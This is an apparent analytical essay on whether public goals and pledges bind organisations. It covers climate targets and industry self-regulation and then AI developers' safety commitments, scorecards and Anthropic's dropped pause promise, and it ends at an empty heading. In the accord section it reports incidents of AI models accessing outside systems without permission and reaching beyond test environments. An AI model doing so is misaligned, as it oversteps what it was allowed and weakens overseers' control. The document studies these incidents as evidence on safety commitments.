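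Giving each member a separate goal is riskier. When members aimed to maximise their own results, the group did much worse than groups with vague goals (d = −1.75). When each member aimed to contribute as much as possible to the group's result, the group did better (d = 1.20). These averages rest on only six and four effect sizes respectively, so they are imprecise, but the pattern is plausible. For example, if an engineer at Alder, the invented developer, has a personal target for features shipped, she loses time for it whenever she helps a colleague check a safety test. Van Mierlo and Kleingeld (2010), in *Goals, Strategies, and Group Performance*, likewise concluded that individual goals can interfere with cooperation, and that hard targets for quantity may push groups into risky strategies when a task requires both speed and accuracy.

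Groups in experiments usually have a handful of members and one task. Kleingeld and colleagues noted a striking lack of recent field studies in organisations.

### Stretch goals in a simulated airline

There is little support in success stories for the belief, common among managers, that a company achieves most when it aims for something that looks almost impossible. Managers often cite companies that set such a goal and succeeded, but companies that set one and failed rarely become case studies.

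Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, tested the idea with a computer simulation of a start-up airline. Players made decisions every simulated quarter about aircraft orders, hiring, fares, marketing spending and services. If they bought aircraft faster than they trained staff, service got worse and customers left. In one experiment, 39 teams of managers from an executive MBA programme ran the airline, and in the other, 59 students each ran it alone. The researchers randomly gave each team or student a moderate profit goal, which about half of earlier players had reached, or a stretch goal, which only about a tenth had. Everyone played the ten-year simulation three times, and the results come from the third.

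| Ten-year profit, $ million | Managers, moderate goal | Managers, stretch goal | Students, moderate goal | Students, stretch goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | about 115 | 144 | 149 | 362 |
| Median | about 115 | 6 | 138 | 185 |
| Standard deviation | 113 | 219 | 115 | 527 |

Stretch goals produced higher averages, but the differences could easily be due to chance. They clearly made outcomes vary much more. Only 19% of the managers' teams and 13% of the students with a stretch goal reached it or came close. A few large successes raised the average, but half the managers' teams with a stretch goal made $6 million or less in ten years.

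Whether this spread is acceptable depends on who bears the losses. Gary and colleagues point out that a venture capital fund can do well if one big success pays for many failures. In safety, successes often don't make up for failures. If one developer releases a model that helps someone start an epidemic, another developer's excellent safeguards don't compensate for it.

The students' questionnaires help to explain the results. Before the first round, students with stretch goals were about as committed to their goals as students with moderate goals were (5.4 against 5.8 on a ten-point scale). Before the third round, commitment had fallen to 4.0 among students with stretch goals and risen slightly to 6.1 among the others. Students with stretch goals were also more willing to take risks and made more drastic changes from quarter to quarter. Many students quietly adopted a lower goal, and some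 who came close to bankruptcy aimed only to survive.

The researchers estimated the goal that players were really pursuing with a simple formula:

goal in practice = C × official goal + (1 − C) × past performance

Here C is commitment to the official goal, from 0 to 1. Suppose Alder promises that no more than 1% of attacks will get past its safety filter, but 21% did last quarter. If C is 0.5, the staff are aiming for 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 21 = 11%. If another bad quarter lowers C to 0.2, they are aiming for 17%, although the goal on Alder's website is still 1%.

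Gary and colleagues estimated from questionnaires that, before the last round, students with stretch goals were aiming for profits 47% below their goals, and students with moderate goals 18% below. Nobody asked the students directly what profit they were aiming for. The simulation also had no public audience or rival departments.

*The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* (Sun, Jia and Oliva, 2025) describes how a manager whose pay depends on this year's results may neglect a long-term company goal, and how departments with different incentives can work against each other. A goal may therefore motivate one department without affecting the company as a whole.

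### What happened to the climate targets for 2020

Climate targets are probably the best-studied corporate pledges that resemble AI safety commitments. Companies set them voluntarily, often years ahead, and report on their own progress. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of these targets are at risk.

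Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies whose emission targets ended in 2020. The companies had reported these targets to CDP, a non-profit that surveys businesses about climate change. By the companies' own reports, 633 (61%) met their target and 88 (8%) failed. The other 320 (31%) kept answering CDP's survey but stopped mentioning the target before it ended, without ever having reported success. Finnair, for example, didn't mention its 2020 target in that year's financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

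Leaving out the vanished targets gives a success rate of 88%, and counting them as failures gives 61%. Neither figure is quite fair, because some companies had replaced an old target with a more ambitious one. Where a vanished target was for total emissions, the researchers could check it against the emissions the company disclosed, and 63% of these companies would have missed their target. If the same was true of the other vanished targets, the real success rate was about 72%.

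Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so Covid-19 doesn't explain them. The companies whose targets disappeared had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. Targets also disappeared more often in countries that require companies to disclose environmental information (34%, against 22% elsewhere). Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies are more tempted to drop a target early where missing it would be more embarrassing. But those countries differ in other ways, and companies elsewhere may have overstated their success.

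The failures received little attention. The researchers found news coverage of only three of the 88 companies that failed, and none of the targets that had vanished. They found sustainability reports from 78 of the 88 companies, and 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. Twelve companies issued press releases about the outcome of their target, and all twelve had met it. On average, failing had no detectable effect on a company's share price, the tone of its press coverage, its environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from its shareholders. However, companies' environmental ratings and press coverage had improved when they first announced the targets.

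The three failures that made the news were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had admitted them in their own reports. In the days after articles with the failure in the headline, shares in Kraft Heinz did about 6% worse than expected and shares in FedEx about 4% worse. Both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases can't show that the articles caused any of this, but they suggest that a missed target can hurt a company if people hear about it, and that a company that keeps quiet may avoid that harm.

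Profit targets get very different treatment. Jiang and colleagues cite research linking a missed earnings target to a lower share price, worse press, smaller bonuses for chief executives and a greater chance that they lose their jobs. Earnings are a single number that companies calculate under detailed accounting rules and publish on a known date, when analysts are waiting for it. Emissions are also a number, but people need a reason to check whether a company met its target.

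### A pledge by the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to join. Members promised to follow over 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. They assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. When King and Lenox evaluated the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

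American law requires larger plants to report their emissions of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency, whether or not they have joined a voluntary programme. King and Lenox used these reports to compare about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these, 130 were in Responsible Care at the start of the 1990s and 160 by 1996. The researchers weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size making similar products.

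Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. Members improved more slowly than non-members in the simplest comparison, and at about the same rate in a stricter comparison of changes within each company or plant.

Over the whole period, though, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. A typical member could truthfully have reported that it joined Responsible Care and then cut its pollution substantially. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme may have contributed little to the reduction.

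King and Lenox suggest that membership partly shielded dirty companies, because outsiders found it harder to tell them from clean ones. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds the problem of free riding. A whole industry suffers when one company causes an accident, so each company gains from the others' efforts even if it makes none itself. AI developers are in a similar position, since if one caused a disaster, all of them would probably face regulation.

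The American nuclear industry's programme did better, according to research that King and Lenox cite. After inspecting plants, its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the threat of a shutdown may not fully explain the better results. King argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes are backed by pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation, and have a clear, impartial way to check whether members comply.

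### Decoupling

Responsible Care may be an example of what sociologists call decoupling, a gap between an organisation's stated policy and its practice, or between its practice and the result it is meant to achieve.

Suppose Alder adopts a policy that a safety team must approve every release. If executives release a model while the team is still testing it, Alder breaks its policy. If the team approves every release on time but its tests can't detect the most dangerous behaviour, Alder follows its policy without making anyone safer. An auditor who checks signatures would catch only the early release.

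Responsible Care allowed both gaps. Because members graded themselves, a company could claim a practice it hadn't put in place. A company could also follow the rules without achieving much. The pollution code required members to keep reducing waste but didn't specify how much. King and Lenox note that a company could have complied by using less office paper.

Decoupling can happen without anyone lying, because the person who writes a policy usually isn't the person who carries it out, and may not know how little has changed. In a large company, the head of communications can sincerely announce a policy that the engineers have never read. Most of the cheating in the previous section was different, because the students were reporting the number of words they had made themselves.

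### Would they have done it anyway?

Companies choose whether to make a pledge, and those that do may have been different from the rest beforehand. Researchers call this selection, and it makes simple comparisons between the two groups misleading.

Suppose a group of companies pledge in 2020 to cut their emissions, and everyone's cuts speed up that year because clean energy gets cheaper.

| | Yearly cut before 2020 | Yearly cut after 2020 | Change |
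|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that pledged | 5% | 6% | +1 point |
| Companies that did not | 1% | 2% | +1 point |

The companies that pledged were already cutting emissions much faster than the others before 2020. Afterwards they cut them three times as fast as the others, but both groups had sped up equally, so the pledge had no effect. Comparing the two groups' changes is called a difference-in-differences analysis. It works only if the groups would have changed equally without the pledge, so researchers often first match each company that pledged with a similar one that didn't.

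Ioannou, Li and Serafeim, in *The Effect of Target Difficulty on Target Completion*, found in CDP's data that companies with harder emission targets completed a higher percentage of them. This is surprising because in the laboratory, hard goals improve performance, but most people still miss them. Hard targets may motivate companies unusually well, but selection could also explain the result. A company that has already ordered cleaner equipment can safely announce an ambitious target, and the equipment then causes both the target and its success. The effect of difficulty was weaker in companies that offered money for reaching targets. Jiang and her co-authors found no link between a target's ambition and failure.

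Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021) reported in *Firm Commitments* that companies that commit to climate targets tend to cut their emissions further afterwards. Sun and colleagues tried to estimate how much of this the targets cause. They studied "science-based" targets, which an outside organisation certifies as ambitious enough to fit the Paris climate agreement. Companies with higher revenue, higher profit margins and better environmental scores were more likely to adopt one. The researchers matched 377 adopters with similar companies, and the adopters' emissions were about 10% lower after adoption than the comparison suggested they would otherwise have been. When the researchers also controlled for changes in size, profit and environmental score, the estimate fell to about 9% and was no longer statistically significant.

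This is weak evidence for an effect, but it isn't evidence that there was none, because the estimate became only slightly smaller and less certain. Most adopters had also had their targets for just a year or two.

The most careful study so far, Dietz and Hastreiter's *Corporate net zero targets* (2026), examines companies' promises to reach net zero emissions, usually by 2050. It reports that the number of such promises among 1,972 large companies rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. Dietz and Hastreiter tested, among other explanations, whether these promises get companies to act sooner, as Locke and Latham's theory predicts. Using a matched sample of 906, they compared companies before and after the promise. The emissions data came from a commercial provider that combines companies' own figures with estimates for those that don't report. Emissions seemed to fall slightly in the first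 few years after a promise, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

Dietz and Hastreiter also examined how companies managed climate issues, using outside assessments based on public documents. Companies that promised net zero improved more than others on demanding practices, such as planning for different climate scenarios. But much of this improvement began the year before the promise, mainly among companies that made it in 2021. They conclude that a promise may formalise or publicly lock in a direction that a company has already taken. Even if a promise follows the change of direction, it could still matter by making the new direction harder to abandon. Testing that would require seeing what companies do when they want to turn back.

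Comparing companies that made a pledge with those that didn't can also understate the pledge's effect, because the pledge may change the whole industry. In the same data, companies that hadn't promised net zero caught up on basic practices, such as publishing a climate policy, perhaps because the pledges made these practices normal for everyone. King and Lenox similarly suggest that Responsible Care may have affected non-members more than members, by drawing attention to the non-members.

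This problem is worse in AI. When all the leading American developers sign the same document, few similar companies remain to compare them with.

Nearly all this research also depends on what companies choose to disclose. Aldy of the Harvard Kennedy School and colleagues found substantial omissions in CDP's survey data, especially in recent years. They also found that corporate targets often mirror government targets, so some of the emissions cuts that follow a corporate target may be due to a law or a carbon tax.

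### Who remembers a company's promise?

The theory of consistency pressure assumes that one person makes a promise, remembers it and feels uncomfortable breaking it. A company has no single memory or conscience. The chief executive who promises net zero by 2050 will almost certainly have left by then. Her successor may feel no duty to defend the promise and may gain by calling it unrealistic. A company's staff can also disagree about what it promised, whereas a person can try to remember what she meant.

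Consistency pressure could still act on a company through particular people, most obviously the executive who made the promise, for as long as she stays. Her reputation is at stake, and she may feel much like a student who has announced a goal to the class. Executives can also shame each other. The chemical industry's association thought its most effective tool was embarrassing chief executives in front of their peers when their companies lagged behind. But members of its Responsible Care program improved no faster than non-members, so embarrassment alone was probably not enough.

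Employees may also hold a company to its promise, especially those who joined because of it. They can object inside the company, talk to journalists or resign. None of these studies measured whether they do, so we don't know how much difference they make.

There is little sign that investors want to hold companies to their public goals. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, examined 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall afterwards. Prices fell further when the target was more credible, and the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut emissions more. Investors apparently believed the credible targets and expected them to cost the companies money. The researchers' earlier study had found no clear market reaction, but it could test only 90 announcements. Atta-Darkua and colleagues also doubt that initiatives led by climate-conscious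 investors do much to reduce companies' emissions.

A promise can also outlast the people who made it if it becomes part of the company's routine. Some companies use an internal carbon price, a charge they add to a project's costs for the emissions it would cause. An analyst who applies it will favour cleaner projects even if she has never heard of the company's climate pledge. At Alder, the equivalent might be release software that blocks a model's publication until a safety team has entered its test results. This check would work even if no one felt pressure to act consistently with the promise. Someone would have to remove it deliberately, whereas a promise that exists only in a press release can lapse without anyone deciding to break it.

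### Which findings carry over?

| Finding about individuals | Nearest evidence from organisations | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, hard goals improve performance | Large effects in small groups, but no clear average gain from stretch goals in simulated companies and small, uncertain cuts after climate pledges | Well to groups, uncertainly to companies |
| People lose commitment to goals they keep missing | Students running a simulated airline did | Plausible, but not tested in real companies |
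| People overstate success when they just miss a goal | Almost a third of companies stopped reporting on their 2020 climate targets | Related behaviour is common, but the studies didn't test for false reports |
| Recognition for a plan can reduce the effort to carry it out | Companies got better ratings and press for announcing targets, but their emissions didn't clearly rise or fall as a result | The recognition does, the loss of effort is unproven |
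| People try to be consistent with what they have said in public | Companies often dropped targets, and few outsiders noticed | Little evidence |
| Effort rises as a goal gets closer | None of these studies tested it | No evidence |

Of the findings about individuals, the effect of hard goals has the best support in organisations, though the evidence is strong only for small groups. There is better evidence that goals disappear in companies than that public promises hold companies to them. This may be partly because researchers can count the targets that disappear, whereas emissions data would not show that a promise had stopped an executive from doing something harmful.

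## How well have AI developers kept their shared commitments?

King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's pledge because American law required plants to report their emissions. No comparable reporting covers AI developers for the years since their first shared pledge in 2023, so the main evidence comes from scorecards that rely heavily on the companies' own documents. Some scorecards rate companies on what they disclose about their conduct, and others on what their policies promise.

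### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check on the 2023 White House commitments. The researchers scored the fifteen companies that made the commitments that year, plus Apple, which joined in July 2024. Each of the eight commitments contains several promises, so they split them into 30 indicators, using the original wording. These include "protect children" and limiting who can access a model's inner workings.

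A company got one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met, and zero for the others. The researchers didn't use leaks, news stories or outside analysis, and they stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. Two of them each scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, working separately. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors.

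The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had joined only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score for this commitment is 17% in the paper's summary and 23% in its results section, but it ranks last with either figure. The averages differ because Palantir is listed in the text among eleven companies with no points but has all three points in the detailed scores.

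### What a zero means

Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could keep the other seven, publish no evidence and score zero on them. Suppose that Alder, the invented developer, and a rival have each done 24 of the 30 things on the list. If Alder publishes evidence for 21 of them and the rival for nine, Alder scores 70% and the rival 30%.

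This matters most for model weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company has good reason not to describe its defences to thieves. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

The scores can also be too generous. Where the wording was vague, the researchers gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse.

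Some companies have published their own accounts of how they met the commitments, and the researchers didn't always agree. Salesforce said it rewards outsiders who report security flaws, but the researchers gave it no point because it didn't specify that the rewards cover its AI systems. They may well do so, in which case Salesforce kept the promise but didn't show it. Meta said it met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. The original text asks companies to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments", which doesn't clearly rule out Meta's reading. But if publishing were enough, this commitment would add little to the separate one on public reporting. Nobody has the job of settling such disputes, because the White House set no test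 for when a company had done enough.

The text was also unclear about which models it covered. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4. A company that stayed behind the leaders could therefore have had no models covered by the commitments. The version for companies that joined in September applied to models more powerful than each company's own best.

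The scores can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody scored the same companies before July 2023. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be the same selection problem as with climate pledges.

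### Specific promises and profitable ones

If the commitments worked like goals in an experiment, companies should have done better on the specific ones than on the vague ones. If companies mainly did what was good for business, they should have done better on the commercially useful ones. In the table, a commitment is specific if two people judging separately would probably agree on whether a company had kept it. It is commercially useful if a company would gain from doing it even if it had never promised to.

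| Commitment | Average score | Specific? | Commercially useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people identify AI-made audio and images | 92% | Fairly | Somewhat |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | Fairly | Partly |
| Research risks to society | 55% | No | Somewhat |
| Share safety information | 53% | Partly | Little |
| Test models for dangerous abilities and other harms | 35% | Fairly | Somewhat |
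| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No | Somewhat |
| Reward outsiders who report faults | 34% | Yes | Somewhat |
| Protect model weights | 23% | Fairly | Very |

These ratings were made after the scores were known. Anyone rating eight items that way can find some pattern in them, so the table can suggest an explanation but can't test one.

Neither column predicts the scores well. The commitment to reward outsiders for reporting faults is among the most specific, yet half the companies scored zero on it. The vague commitment to research risks to society had the third-highest score, partly because vague wording makes it easier to earn a point. The top score is also inflated, because companies that make no audio or image models got those points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

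Protecting model weights is probably the most commercially useful commitment, since a company whose model is stolen can lose its main product. Most of these companies have therefore very likely done something to protect their weights. The low score probably reflects how little they disclosed, because they gain from protecting their weights but not from describing how they do it.

The scores may therefore depend more on whether a company benefits from talking about something. The public reporting commitment allows the cleanest comparison because a company can publish all the required information in one document. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which is also good advertising, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. Similarly, all sixteen had joined a forum on safety standards, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public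 information with the government.

A fairer test would have several people rate the items in a new pledge before anyone scored the companies on it.

### Who published a framework after Seoul?

In May 2024, the sixteen Seoul signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, which was held in Paris in February 2025. This promise should be one of the easiest to check because it had a deadline and required a public document.

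*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published a framework by the time of the assessment. The count includes any company with a framework, regardless of whether it signed at Seoul or when it published, so at least a quarter of the sixteen signatories missed the deadline.

At least two signatories still had no framework more than two years after the Seoul summit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 2026, found none from Mistral in France or Z.ai in China, which signed as Zhipu AI. The five signatories that also signed the White House accord in September 2026 (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) had all published one. This is mildly encouraging for the accord's deadlines, most of which a company can also meet by arranging or writing something.

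### Promises that are hard to break

A company can keep its Seoul promise by publishing a framework that commits it to very little. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria, including whether the company says how much risk it will accept and whether anyone independent checks its decisions.

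Anthropic's safety framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best company on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a lot just by copying their competitors. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest for risk governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), at 20% versus 75%. Companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet.

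The policies' vague wording is a more serious problem than their low scores, which the researchers say may be natural in such a young field. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often depend on words like "severe" that nobody can measure. The researchers concluded that such wording makes it hard to predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its commitments.

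Suppose an AI developer, Alder, writes in its safety framework, "If a model poses a severe biological risk, we may consider delaying its release." Alder then finds that a new model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus. Its executives discuss a delay for ten minutes and release the model the next day. Alder has kept its commitment, and would have kept it even without the discussion, because "may" allows either and Alder decides what is severe. Now suppose the framework reads, "If outside experts find that a model helps novices complete any of these five steps, we will not release it until they have retested it and found that it no longer does." An outsider who knew the experts' results and the release date could tell whether Alder had broken this commitment.

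Stelling and colleagues scored whether companies had made commitments, not how good those commitments were or whether companies acted on them. The study is therefore evidence of what companies have promised, not of how safely they behave. A careless company could score higher than a careful one if its document contained more commitments.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their overall approach to safety. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including testing for dangerous abilities, current harms and protection for whistleblowers. The institute collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about. They could weight the indicators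 as they liked, and the overall score is the average of the six area scores.

| Company | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Safety framework grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- |
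| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | not graded | F | F |

(The index also gives OpenAI's overall grade as C+ in one place, but 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.)

These grades combine promises, disclosure, research and actual harms, and some indicators cover things a company never promised to do, so the grades don't measure how many promises a company has kept. A company can even earn credit for a promise it hasn't kept. Z.ai has no safety framework, but its grade for safety frameworks got a small boost because it had signed safety commitments. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful.

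Changes in the grades are hard to interpret too. Since the winter edition, the institute has added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one expert has joined the panel. xAI fell from D to F, but it also failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition.

The index and the SaferAI study both rank Anthropic's framework first, but these results aren't independent. To assess frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, although the institute's own panel chose the grades.

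The institute's grades partly reflect its own views about what AI companies should do. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could keep every promise it had made and still lose marks for opposing this ban. The effect on the ranking is probably small. If all indicators in an area counted equally, this one would make up a tenth of its area's score and a sixtieth of the overall score. Moving from the worst grade to the best on it would add only 0.07 points, compared with Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI. The choice of experts probably matters more. The panel includes people well known for warning about extreme risks from AI, and a more optimistic panel might have given higher grades for the same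 evidence.

The index's evidence that companies have weakened their commitments is more useful, because anyone can check it by comparing old and new documents. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Anthropic replaced its pledge with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework lets the company adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently.

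A promise that depends on competitors can fail even if no one decides to abandon it. If Alder and two rivals each promise to pause only when the other two do, all three can keep their promises without ever pausing. Unlike free riding in the chemical industry, this breaks no rules, because each promise lets the company wait for the others.

The same companies have strengthened other parts of their frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, and Meta's describes threats in more detail. The companies have therefore expanded the parts that mostly require more analysis while weakening the promise that could prevent a product launch. One would expect this if they were making their goals easier to meet, but also if they had learned more about the risks and decided that pausing alone would achieve little. Stelling and colleagues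 also found weakened commitments, and pointed out that outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart unless companies list their changes and give reasons for them.

### The White House accord

The September 2026 accord has no track record yet because its first deadlines fall on 31 December. It covers both current and future models. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super intelligence" in the accord's title is just President Trump's preferred name for AI.

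Mascellino describes the accord's four layers of checks. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor assesses them independently. A board committee oversees all of this and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Nearly all of the accord's commitments are to do certain work, but one is to achieve a result. Companies should ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This is the closest the accord comes to a safety goal, and it is very hard to meet. Anthropic had already reported four cases of its models accessing outside systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Three of the six signatories had therefore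 recently fallen short of the standard they signed. Since people may give up on a target that seems out of reach, a limit on incidents that falls over time might work better than requiring none.

The deadlines agreed in December apply only to the work. Stan lists five.

| Due | Promise | Could an outsider check it? | How could a company meet it without lowering risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team | Rename an existing team |
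| 31 December | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company names the auditor | Let the auditor see very little |
| 31 December | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | Yes | Leave the hard steps until last |
| 31 January | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them | Set a very low minimum |
| 31 January | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | Only if the company reports it | Hold a short meeting that changes nothing |

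The deadlines set clear dates for the work but much less clear standards for its quality. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying the controls will monitor models "around critical areas". IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the American outlet Semafor, notes that nobody has fully defined these areas. The companies have less than two months to set minimum standards for monitoring them.

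The promises are harder for some companies to keep than for others. Anthropic already has detailed accountability arrangements in its framework, so forming another team may change little. The Future of Life Institute's experts found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, so the same promise could change more there. The auditor could be a bigger change for most of the companies, because the experts found that almost none had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. They criticised Anthropic and Google DeepMind for having no independent or formal audit.

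The accord also has an audience that can follow up on it, which the 2023 commitments mostly lacked. Wang and colleagues considered the lack of any way to monitor progress a key flaw in those commitments. This time, the White House created an AI task force, which had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). In December, the task force met the companies to discuss how they would carry out the accord, and that meeting produced the dates. The experiments on accountability suggest that this follow-up should help.

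That pressure will be weak if the audience is easily satisfied. At the signing, Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models, although the accord asks auditors to do something very similar. Calling the agreement "morally binding" appeals to the companies' wish to be consistent, but there is little evidence that such appeals work on companies when nobody checks.

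The accord doesn't settle what should happen when safety work would delay a product. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was no conflict between innovation and safety. On the same day, Duball writes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over the hack. Company emails seen by the newspaper showed executives asking for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. If this account is right, OpenAI had the kind of conflict that Huang denied. Wang and colleagues would have missed it, because they didn't count leaks or journalism.

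### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House principle on safety and honesty makes a poor goal, and the other principles are no better. According to LaCasse, the others call for keeping humans in control of AI, protecting the environment, and acting with prudence, fairness and respect for human dignity. None of these has a deadline or a point at which a company would have finished.

Some of the principles could become goals if a company added the missing details. To keep humans in control, for example, Alder could promise that by June its staff will be able to stop any of its models within a minute, and that an outside tester will check this every month without warning. This would cover only a small part of human control, but it would be specific enough to show whether Alder had kept its promise.

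Without such details, a future scorecard would probably give companies flattering scores. Wang and colleagues had to decide what counted as protecting children, and they gave credit for any constructive step. Under the same rule, nearly every company that took part at Dumfries House could earn full marks for work it was already doing.

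## What happened to Anthropic's commitment to pause development?

Anthropic's promise to pause is an unusually well-documented case of an AI developer withdrawing a safety commitment. The company made the promise in September 2023 and dropped it in February 2026. It has published every version of the policy, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, has explained at length why he wanted to remove the promise.

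### The promise and its footnotes

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and more dangerous models needed a higher level. In the first version, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI.

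In its 2023 announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic called its commitments a "current best guess" and said its board could change them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. Karnofsky says the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) based the promise on thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as significantly helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. If the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. The model then needed the third level of safeguards, ASL-3, which was meant to protect against misuse and against theft of model weights by criminals and other non-state attackers.

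If those safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't do that either, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It also promised not to train anything equally capable in the meantime. If a model in training reached the same level of capability, Anthropic would pause training until its security was good enough.

This pause clause was narrower than commonly thought. A footnote allowed training to resume once protections against theft were in place, even if protections against misuse weren't ready. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, so the clause could apply again only when a model needed the next level, ASL-4. The company hadn't yet written the ASL-4 standard in detail.

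Another footnote allowed for the possibility that a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since Anthropic's own models would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. A careful reader could have known in 2025 that the pause depended partly on competitors, but most readers probably remembered the opening lines, where Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

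### Which way the changes went

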